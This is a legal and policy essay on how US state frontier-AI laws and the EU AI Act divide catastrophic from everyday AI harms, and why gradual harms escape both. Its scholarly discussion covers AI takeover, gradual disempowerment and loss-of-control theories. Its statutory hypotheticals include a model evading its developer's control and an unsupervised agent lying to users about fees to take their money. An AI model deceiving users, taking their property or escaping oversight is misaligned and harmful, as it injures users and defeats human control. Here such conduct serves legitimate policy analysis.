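# The Costs of Splitting Catastrophic and Everyday AI Harms into Separate Legal Regimes

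## Two kinds of AI law and the harms between them

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) largely through two kinds of law. The catastrophic-risk regime applies to the few companies that train the most capable models and covers rare, very large disasters, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. The everyday-harm regime applies to the many businesses that sell or use AI products and covers discrimination, consumer deception, privacy and chatbot safety. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) described the same two tracks in American state legislatures, with some considering bills on "frontier" models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and others considering bills on companion chatbots, mental-health treatment or automated decisions.

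Some harms fit neither description well. Gradual harms become serious only when many small effects add up over time or across people. A chatbot that slightly shifts each user's opinions may change what a whole population believes without noticeably harming any one user. An agency whose staff accept a system's recommendations for years may eventually have nobody who can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. What each kind of law covers determines whether such harms escape both, and whether the separation is the reason.

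### One law of each kind

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office also receives reports of serious incidents, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

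The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) deals with decisions about individuals. It applies when software that processes personal data plays more than a trivial part in deciding someone's access to education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. A business that uses such software must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what the software contributed. The person can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have the decision reviewed by a human who can overrule it. The act excludes advertising, product recommendations, search and content moderation. It also excludes chatbots that answer questions or generate content, provided that they are not marketed or intended for these decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. Only the Attorney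 General can enforce the act, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 and four-tenths of a full-time post for the first fiscal year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) reached its final form in March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. Developers will also send their incident reports to that department, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains. The Attorney General can sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier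 AI Models*. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers there must hire an auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that this duty begins in 2028 and that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act.

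These three states also have laws on everyday harms. California and New York regulate companion chatbots, for example, and Illinois forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. The European Union put both kinds of rule into one statute, the AI Act, but separated the rules for models (the trained components) from the rules for systems (the products built around them).

| Law | Regime | Who has duties | For what harm | Who administers or enforces |
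|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic-risk | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Catastrophic-risk | Frontier developers, mainly the largest | Catastrophic risk | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | Catastrophic-risk | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk | Attorney General |
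| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Everyday-harm | Developers and business users of automated decision tools | Adverse decisions about individuals | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Catastrophic-risk | Providers of the most advanced models | Systemic risk | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Everyday-harm | Providers and business users of the systems | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Mainly national authorities |

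The two regimes are less separate than their names suggest. In all four states, an attorney general has a part in enforcement and also handles ordinary consumer fraud. The regimes there differ mostly in the content of their statutes. SB 53 measures harm within one incident, and Colorado's act measures it within one decision. Neither act requires anyone to add up small effects across many people or many months. Colorado's Attorney General must report to the legislature each year from 2028, but the required figures cover only the number of enforcement actions and of chances to fix violations, not the outcomes of the decisions themselves.

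### How small harms could become large ones

Kasirzadeh (2024) gives the fullest account of why the accumulation of smaller harms might matter. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. On the decisive route, the one most writers have had in mind, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe. Typically, a superintelligent system pursues a badly chosen goal and no one can stop it. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

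Kasirzadeh breaks the accumulative route to catastrophe into steps. Many different AI systems cause local disturbances, such as fabricated videos, security breaches or sudden job losses. Each disturbance spreads along particular connections between institutions, so it affects only some clusters of them. Disturbances from separate clusters then combine and strengthen one another, as when distrust caused by fabricated media makes a financial panic harder to calm. As this continues, society loses its capacity to correct itself, and each new shock becomes more likely to make existing problems worse. Past some threshold, a modest shock is enough to cause a catastrophe.

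Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. An AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already weakened by manipulation, crash. A public used to disinformation turns to unrest, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. An attack on that scale could well meet SB 53's threshold if a frontier model carried it out. The gradual damage of the preceding years would not, although on Kasirzadeh's account that damage determines whether society can recover.

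This is a thought experiment. Kasirzadeh attaches no probabilities to it, leaves locating the thresholds to later work, and calls for simulations to test the idea. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and argues in reply that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered.

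She concludes from the theory that the separate frameworks experts and officials use for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed. She calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". This is the closest the literature comes to directly criticizing the two-regime arrangement, though she criticizes ways of classifying and assessing risk more than particular statutes.

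In 2025, Jan Kulveit and co-authors proposed a different theory, gradual disempowerment. Institutions have served people partly because they depended on people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and voters. If machines become the more competitive choice for most of these roles, institutions will depend less on people, and people will have less influence over them. This requires no collapse or trigger. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how the process would unfold in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated material comes to steer what people value and believe, possibly by exploiting their weaknesses. In politics, an efficient AI-run bureaucracy develops in which citizens have no real part.

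*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the outcome as a compounding build-up of local and often rational delegations, from individuals up to whole societies. For example, one hospital hands its scheduling to software because the software is better at it, and then another hospital does the same. No model malfunctions and nobody breaks a law. Kulveit's theory is harder for a regulator than Kasirzadeh's because it may never produce an incident, whereas Kasirzadeh's ends in a disaster that someone would have to report.

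### The missing last step

Critics have focused on when a loss of influence becomes permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a complete case for permanent disempowerment would need separate evidence for each of four steps: AI takes over important authority, people's meaningful control erodes, the realistic means of regaining it disappear, and the loss then becomes permanent. "Delegation alone does not establish this endpoint," the paper notes, because people may still be able to overrule or replace a system, or may have institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. A scenario that describes only growing reliance on AI therefore does not show that the loss would be irreversible.

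A commenter who appears to be one of Kulveit's co-authors, or Kulveit himself, has conceded a similar point. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the LessWrong forum, the commenter agreed that the paper's link to the risk of an AI takeover "isn't very fleshed-out", but thought that gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely. A takeover would supply the theory's last step, but it would be sudden, so the theory would then depend on the kind of event it was meant to do without.

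Jedlička argues that both theories describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, above all organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck for limits on AI in 2023. He expects more such resistance, with different results in the United States, China and Europe. This slightly overstates what Kasirzadeh leaves out. Her model allows for temporary recoveries, and in one of her examples citizens resist surveillance and governments respond by increasing it. But she does assume that resistance fails, and gives little reason why it must. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

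A further objection, from the online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that a slow process gives people time to study the problem as it unfolds and respond better than they could today, perhaps with the help of powerful AI.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers one possible way to fill in the missing step. It argues that each decision that bypasses human officials weakens their institution's capacity for judgement, until people still vote and hold office but lack the expertise and standing to contest what the machines decide. If that is right, it also answers Jedlička, because nobody would know enough to resist effectively. The argument remains a hypothesis, since it concerns an imagined world around 2049, after AI has reached general human-level ability.

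A stronger reply for legal purposes is that a regulator need not settle whether the harm is permanent. SB 53's threshold of 50 people is far below extinction, and Kasirzadeh allows a weaker reading of her theory in which harms accumulate into a catastrophe that humanity survives. Even reversible damage to public debate or to officials' competence would be reason enough to want a law that can detect it. The objection about time also supports such a law, because a slow harm gives people time to respond only if somebody is measuring it, and law largely determines who has to measure what.

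### Separate research fields, separate laws

The two regimes resemble two research communities. AI ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and harms that have already happened, while AI safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score how far 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the fields, engaged with the other side. The model classified 95.4% of them as "disengagement". Only 59 papers counted as serious attempts to connect the two fields.

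The percentage overstates the hostility between the fields, because it puts a technical paper on fair lending that never mentions biological weapons in the same category as one whose authors refuse on principle to discuss them. It is still a striking measure of how little the fields discuss each other's concerns.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that the divide shapes which risks governments put first. The statutes fit that account. SB 53's opening findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, all standard topics in AI safety, while Colorado's first AI act, from 2024, was about algorithmic discrimination, a central topic in AI ethics. This resemblance does not establish that one caused the other. Legislators had their own reasons for a narrow frontier law, and in the same findings they expressed a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies. Colorado could build on existing consumer-protection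 law.

### When the split is to blame

A harm that no law covers is not by itself evidence against keeping the regimes apart. It counts as a gap caused by the split only if three conditions hold together:

- Both regimes miss the harm.
- General law does not reach it. General law here means negligence (liability for injuries caused by a lack of reasonable care), product liability (liability for defective goods) and bans on deceptive business practices.
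- A joined regime could have covered it.

A regime misses a harm when none of its duties or powers applies to the harm itself. Suppose many lenders use the same flawed model, and each turns down a few more applicants than it should. Colorado's act would give every rejected applicant a notice and a chance of review. But it would not require anyone to look at the pattern across lenders, so it would miss that pattern even though it covers each decision.

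General law applies whether or not a legislature has passed a law on AI. Colorado's act expressly preserves product liability, consumer-protection and anti-discrimination law, and complying with the act is no defence to claims under those laws. Gradual harms are hard to address through private lawsuits, because a plaintiff usually has to show an identifiable injury and its cause, and someone whose share of the damage is tiny has little reason to sue. Public officials who enforce bans on deception often do not need to prove that any particular person was hurt, so those bans are the part of general law most likely to reach a gradual harm.

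The requirement about a joined regime is the easiest to apply too loosely, because one can imagine a law that would have prevented almost any harm. It should be met only when joining the regimes would itself have made the difference, by combining duties, information or powers that are now separate. Colorado's change of law does not meet it. The state's 2024 act obliged companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the 2026 act dropped that duty. Some protection was lost, though anti-discrimination law still applies, but the loss came from a legislature's choice to change a single regime, not from the boundary with frontier regulation. Other harms may go unregulated because nobody can yet measure them or because a constitution protects the speech involved, and merging the regimes would solve neither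 problem.

In a case that did pass, an emergency-services office would hold a developer's confidential risk summaries, and a consumer-protection unit would hold complaints about products built on the same model. Each file would look minor on its own. An official would need both to see the harm, and no official would have both.

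## How American frontier laws define catastrophe

Officials can compare two files on the same model only if a law requires companies to produce them. In the catastrophic-risk regime, that duty depends on how the law defines "catastrophic risk". Nearly all of SB 53's safety frameworks, risk assessments and reports to the state concern that category. The act's special protection for employees who raise an alarm applies only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk or the company has broken the act. SB 53 does not require developers to study harms outside the definition.

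### Four tests and the exclusions

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. A risk has to pass four tests before a developer's full duties apply to it.

The model test applies the computing and revenue thresholds to general-purpose models, which the act calls foundation models. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the 10^26 operations, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million. A company that passes both thresholds is a *large* frontier developer. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, and only they can face the act's civil penalties. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing each model's release date and intended uses. The test doesn't consider how many people use a model, so a small, specialised model could screen half the country's job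 applicants and remain outside the act.

The severity test is the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk must be foreseeable, but the model need only "materially contribute" to the harm and need not be its main cause. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, a market crash helps cause the collapse, but under SB 53 the fall in share prices would not count toward the $1 billion, however large it was. Neither figure measures false beliefs or lost professional skills unless they lead to injuries or property losses.

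The single-incident rule requires all of those deaths, injuries or losses to arise from one incident. The act does not define "incident".

The conduct test requires the incident to involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
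- evading the control of its developer or user.

The human oversight condition applies to cyberattacks as well as to the other crimes, so an attack that a human hacker closely directs from start to finish does not meet it. The model itself must evade control, which it does not do when staff give up control by gradually ceasing to check its recommendations.

The act then excludes three kinds of risk: harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information matters most for gradual harms. A chatbot that repeats a bad remedy from a website to ten million people may spread it far more widely than the website did, but the exclusion may still apply because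 the information is the same.

### An assistant with 200 million users

Suppose a large frontier developer offers an assistant with 200 million users. Each year, the assistant contributes to one serious injury per million users, perhaps through poor medical advice, and costs each user $10, perhaps by steering people towards worse-value purchases. These rates are invented, but they are low enough that few users would notice anything wrong. They add up to 200 serious injuries a year, four times SB 53's figure, and $2 billion in losses, twice its figure.

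No single incident in the example comes close to either threshold, since the largest is one injury or one loss of $10. At these rates, an incident would have to involve more than 50 million users to pass the injury threshold and more than 100 million to pass the property threshold.

The assistant also fails the conduct test, because poor medical advice is not help with a weapon, and steering someone towards an expensive product is not ordinarily theft. To bring this assistant within SB 53, the legislature would therefore have to rewrite the list of conduct as well as remove the single-incident rule.

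General law could cover part of the harm. The 200 injured people could sue for negligence or product liability, and the Attorney General could act if the steering was deceptive. The example therefore does not necessarily show a gap caused by the split. But a lawsuit over one injury might not reveal the other 199, and SB 53 does not require the developer to calculate the total.

### Whether one defect makes one incident

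A lawyer for the injured users might argue that all 200 injuries came from the same defect in the model and so belong to one incident. SB 53 gives this argument some support, because it leaves "incident" undefined and requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. If a developer released a faulty update and thousands of copies of the model launched cyberattacks that night, a court could reasonably treat all the attacks as one incident.

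The rest of the text weighs against treating harm that builds up over a year as a single incident. A report of a critical safety incident must give its date, which suggests an event that happens at a particular time. The incident must also involve the model doing something on the conduct list, and having a defect is not conduct. Almost every harm from a model can be traced to some feature of its design or training, so if a shared cause were enough, the single-incident rule would exclude almost nothing.

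The history of the wording also makes the lawyer's broad reading harder to defend. The legislature passed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A June version, described in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), counted damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". The final bill, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the idea in the phrase "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills, so SB 53's omission of similar words looks deliberate. This evidence is indirect, since SB 1047 never became law.

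### An agent that steals $10 at a time

The example would meet the conduct test if the assistant instead worked as an unsupervised agent, lied to each user about a fee and kept the $10.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes "fraud" in its summary of the crimes that the three state laws cover, but the statutes are narrower. They list theft, "including theft by false pretense", which broadly means using a deliberate lie to get someone to hand over property. The false fee fits that description, but a lie that changes someone's vote does not because no property changes hands.

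Theft requires intent, and the act does not explain how to find intent in software. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 addressed this by comparing the software to a human "with the requisite mental state" who did the same thing. Under SB 53, the test is only whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it. A court might assume the intent, or a developer might argue that even a human who overcharges by mistake has not stolen anything. It is also unclear how much supervision counts as "meaningful". A company that reviewed a sample of the agent's conversations could argue that it had supervised the agent. The definition clearly excludes a human swindler who uses a model to write messages and approves each one.

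If the false fees do count as theft by an unsupervised model, the example fails only the single-incident rule, and the outcome would depend on timing. An agent that took $10 from 150 million people in one afternoon would plausibly have caused a single incident costing $1.5 billion. If it took the same money from the same people over a year, no single incident would be large enough to count. California prosecutors can add small thefts together when they follow one plan, but SB 53 has no such provision for its billion-dollar threshold. Consumer-protection law would still apply to the false fees, so the people who lost money would not depend on SB 53 for a remedy.

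### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" and defined it more loosely in most respects.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, plus some fine-tuned versions | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Severity | "Mass casualties", with no number, or at least $500 million in damage for most categories | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
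| Linked events | No single-incident rule; a series of cyberattacks could count | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, including those for which the model gives precise instructions | Attacks on any target, but only without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, under limited human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
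| Evading control | No separate category | Included |
| Other harms | Grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity | None |

The agent that steals $10 from each user would have had a good chance of falling under SB 1047. Theft requires intent, the losses would be four times the bill's $500 million threshold, and the bill would not have required the thefts to form a single incident. The assistant that gives poor advice is a harder case. The strongest argument for covering it would have relied on the bill's open category for other grave harms. Lawyers could have argued over whether 200 scattered injuries a year were comparable to mass casualties, but SB 53 leaves no room for that argument.

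SB 1047 still focused on disasters. Eight of California's 52 members of Congress opposed it, and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes their complaint that it was "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks like misinformation, discrimination" and job losses. In his veto message, Newsom similarly objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

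SB 53 adopted neither suggestion. It kept the computing threshold and added one based on revenue. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (listed here under GovBuddy), late amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the one for catastrophic risk, and added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and lost equity value. However, the death threshold fell from more than 100 in an earlier committee analysis to 50 in the enacted law. This change extends the law to smaller sudden disasters, but not to harms spread over many events.

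### New York and Illinois adopt the same words

New York adopted California's definition after a negotiation. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The compromise kept some of New York's provisions but took much of its language from California. The Assembly text of the amendment, in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It has the same thresholds, single-incident rule, conduct list and exclusions, and a separate section on lost equity value.

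The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text sent to the governor, does the same. The 200-million-user assistant would therefore get the same result in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the shared template a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere.

The laws differ in the provisions surrounding the definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois's independent audits check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and model disclosures, and those frameworks deal with catastrophic risk as the act defines it. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant without asking how many small injuries its assistant had contributed to.

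New York's act also states that it does not prevent a large developer from arguing that another person, company or factor was responsible for a harm. This argument matters more for gradual harms than for sudden ones. After a cyberattack, investigators may be able to identify the model that carried it out. If public trust declines over several years, any one developer can blame its competitors, social media and politicians, and may well be partly right.

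The three states also differ in how easily their definitions of catastrophe could change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". SB 53 does not require any official to regularly reconsider what counts as a catastrophe. In New York and Illinois, the agencies that receive incident reports must publish annual reports that include any recommended updates to their states' acts. They could recommend counting linked incidents together, though New York's first report is not due until 2028 and Illinois's is not due until 2029.

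### Why the drafters chose a narrow definition

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. They told policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. The committee's September 2025 analysis (GovBuddy) uses this idea to justify the conduct list, explaining that each item involves a capability that once required expert knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one.

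Marginal risk is a sensible way to choose among sudden dangers, but it works less well for gradual harms if legislators judge each interaction separately. A persuasive chatbot may have little effect in any one conversation but still shift public opinion a great deal over a billion conversations.

In its analysis, the committee warned that chatbots could make large parts of the population susceptible to the messages of a few powerful actors, and that such exploitation on a large scale could undermine democratic institutions. It also discussed job losses and the danger of hospitals and banks depending on a few models with the same flaws. The legislature had this analysis when it passed the bill, but the bill's definition of catastrophe does not include any of these harms in their own right.

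Certainty is the best argument for the single-incident rule. When California's Department of Technology recommends new thresholds, it must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer can test before release whether a model helps with weapons, but not how many small injuries it will contribute to over the next year, because that depends on who uses it and how. Developers may never learn of injuries involving products that other companies build on their models. A law requiring developers to add up such harms would need a source of data as well as a new definition. The single-incident rule avoids that problem, although leaving "incident" undefined reduces some of the certainty.

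The narrow definition also kept costs down. Anthropic, a frontier developer that supported SB 53, told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed, while sparing smaller companies. Requiring developers to track cumulative harm would probably have meant new work for all of them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to the bill's cost, calling a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also argued that the revenue threshold made little sense if the aim was to prevent catastrophes, since smaller companies could build dangerous models too. The experts had cautioned in their report against general thresholds based on developer size.

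The need to pass a bill explains much of the rest. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, and the committee attributed the late amendments to opposition. But the committee did not list the single-incident rule among those amendments, and it stated the rule in its analysis without giving a separate reason for it.

The case for a narrow definition was stronger under SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A vague definition could have kept a useful product off the market. SB 53 mainly requires companies to describe how they manage risks and to report some of what they find, so a mistake about its scope would usually mean extra paperwork for a company. The legislature could therefore have adopted a broader definition than SB 1047's, but it narrowed the definition when it lightened the duties.

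## How the EU AI Act divides model risks from system risks

A legislature can separate the two regimes without defining catastrophe narrowly. The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, but its definition of systemic risk doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident, and it expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. The experts who drafted the detailed model rules at first listed large-scale discrimination alongside biological weapons. They later left discrimination mostly to the system rules and other laws, which they expected to handle it better.

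### Models by capability, systems by use

Under the EU AI Act, OpenAI's GPT-6 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Its scope article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists providers of systems and providers of models separately.

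The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added one during the negotiations, most likely because such models did not fit the original scheme well. The scheme sorted systems into risk tiers largely by their purpose, and a model that can write poems, screen job applicants and debug code has no single purpose. ChatGPT, which made these models famous, appeared in November 2022, a year and a half after the proposal.

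The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company identifies the systemic risks of a new model, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If any risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. It cannot release the model until it has judged all the risks acceptable, and it must report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules.

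High-risk systems are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or tools for sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Most duties fall on the company that puts the system on the market, which may be a small software firm using someone else's model. The company must manage the system's risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and some private users must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

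### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The draft would have required signatories to base their risk assessments on a set list of risks. A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice* reports that the list included large-scale discrimination as well as cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* also mentions the use of models to automate AI research.

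The early list also made more room for gradual harms. The summary in Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft general-purpose AI code of practice* puts loss of trust in the media and "oversimplification of knowledge" under manipulation. Both can happen without a manipulator and would develop over years. The final Code's category, harmful manipulation, covers only the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour.

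In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination and privacy to a list of optional risks. The final Code followed in July 2025 with an arrangement somewhere between the two earlier ones. Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
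- harmful manipulation.

Each signatory must also list other risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples in the Code. The signatory then examines these risks and decides which are systemic. The Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, public mental health, democratic processes and economic security, as well as concentration of power. The Code separately lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk.

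The Code's later duties apply only to the risks that the company has identified as systemic, so a company that decides discrimination is not systemic has no such duties for it. If the company does identify discrimination, it must test the model for it, monitor the effects after release and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. For the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers of danger based on what the model can do, but for discrimination it may choose other criteria if tiers do not suit.

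### The condition that decides most cases

A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. Discrimination by a widely used model could plausibly meet both conditions. A third condition is harder to meet. The risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

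A strict reading of this condition would exclude any harm that a weaker model could also cause. It would rule out discrimination, which simple scoring software caused long before chatbots existed. It would also rule out much of the mandatory list, because weaker models can write propaganda and help hackers too. The drafters must therefore have intended a looser reading, in which a risk qualifies if greater capability makes it substantially worse.

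Discrimination might pass that looser test. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, raised the point in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), citing research that found larger language models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understand the dialect better. This is good evidence that progress in AI does not automatically remove bias. But it is one finding about one dialect, from models now several generations old, so a developer could reasonably ask for newer results before treating bias as a frontier risk.

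CDT also argues that the drafters gave too little weight to scale. The Act's preamble says that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and it mentions harmful bias. A modest bias in a model that thousands of companies build on could do more damage than a severe one in a model nobody uses. This is a strong argument about what the law should cover, but it is weaker as a reading of the current text. The definition mentions reach when it describes a risk's impact, but it still requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

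The Code lists six further characteristics that count towards a finding of systemic risk, though none is essential.

| Characteristic | Effect on gradual harms |
|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Depends on the harm; disputed for discrimination |
| Grows with the model's reach | Favours them, since small effects add up across many users |
| Can happen fast enough to outpace safeguards | Counts against them |
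| Can set off other risks or chain reactions | Favours them; close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative route |
| Is hard or impossible to reverse | Favours them if the damage lasts, which may be hard to show early on |
| A few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage | Usually counts against them |

A slow harm can qualify because companies do not have to add up these characteristics or reach a minimum score. The Code also directs companies to consider how quickly people are adopting a model. It generally treats all versions of a model that together create a risk as one model, so a developer could not easily clear each version separately on the ground that the version contributes little to the risk. The Code lists interactions with other companies' models as a source of risk, but it does not require anyone to total the effects of competing models.

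The scattered injuries from the imaginary assistant with 200 million users could count as a systemic risk if bad medical advice was specific to the most advanced models. The drafters also put harmful manipulation on the mandatory list, which shows that they were willing to include a harm that can build slowly and left discrimination off for some other reason.

### The drafters' reason

The third draft, as CDT quotes it, explained that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". It named the rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

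There is a good practical case for this division. Whether a model discriminates depends partly on how people use it. The same model may translate letters fairly and rank job applicants unfairly, and the company selling the recruitment tool is better placed to find that out. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2024) also assumed that only a small number of companies would be covered, and warned that the Code might need significant changes otherwise. The experts responsible for the final safety chapter put the number at 5 to 15. They expected hundreds of models to pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Adding every social harm to the list would have made it harder to keep the Code focused on what only these companies can assess.

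In March 2025, CDT replied by going through the named laws one at a time. Both the Code and the law have changed since then.

### High-risk rules and the Digital Omnibus

CDT's first objection, which still applies, is that a product can contain a model with systemic risk without being a high-risk system. The Act classifies the model and the product separately, so few or no duties may apply to the product.

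CDT argues that even when a product is high-risk, its maker may be unable to fix a problem in the model. The duty to manage risks covers only those the maker can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information. CDT adds that the duty to check data for bias applies to the model only if one company provides both the model and the product. This is broadly right, but a company that trains no model must still apply the data rules to its testing data, and that testing could reveal a bias inherited from the supplier. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights is even narrower, because it does not apply to most private businesses.

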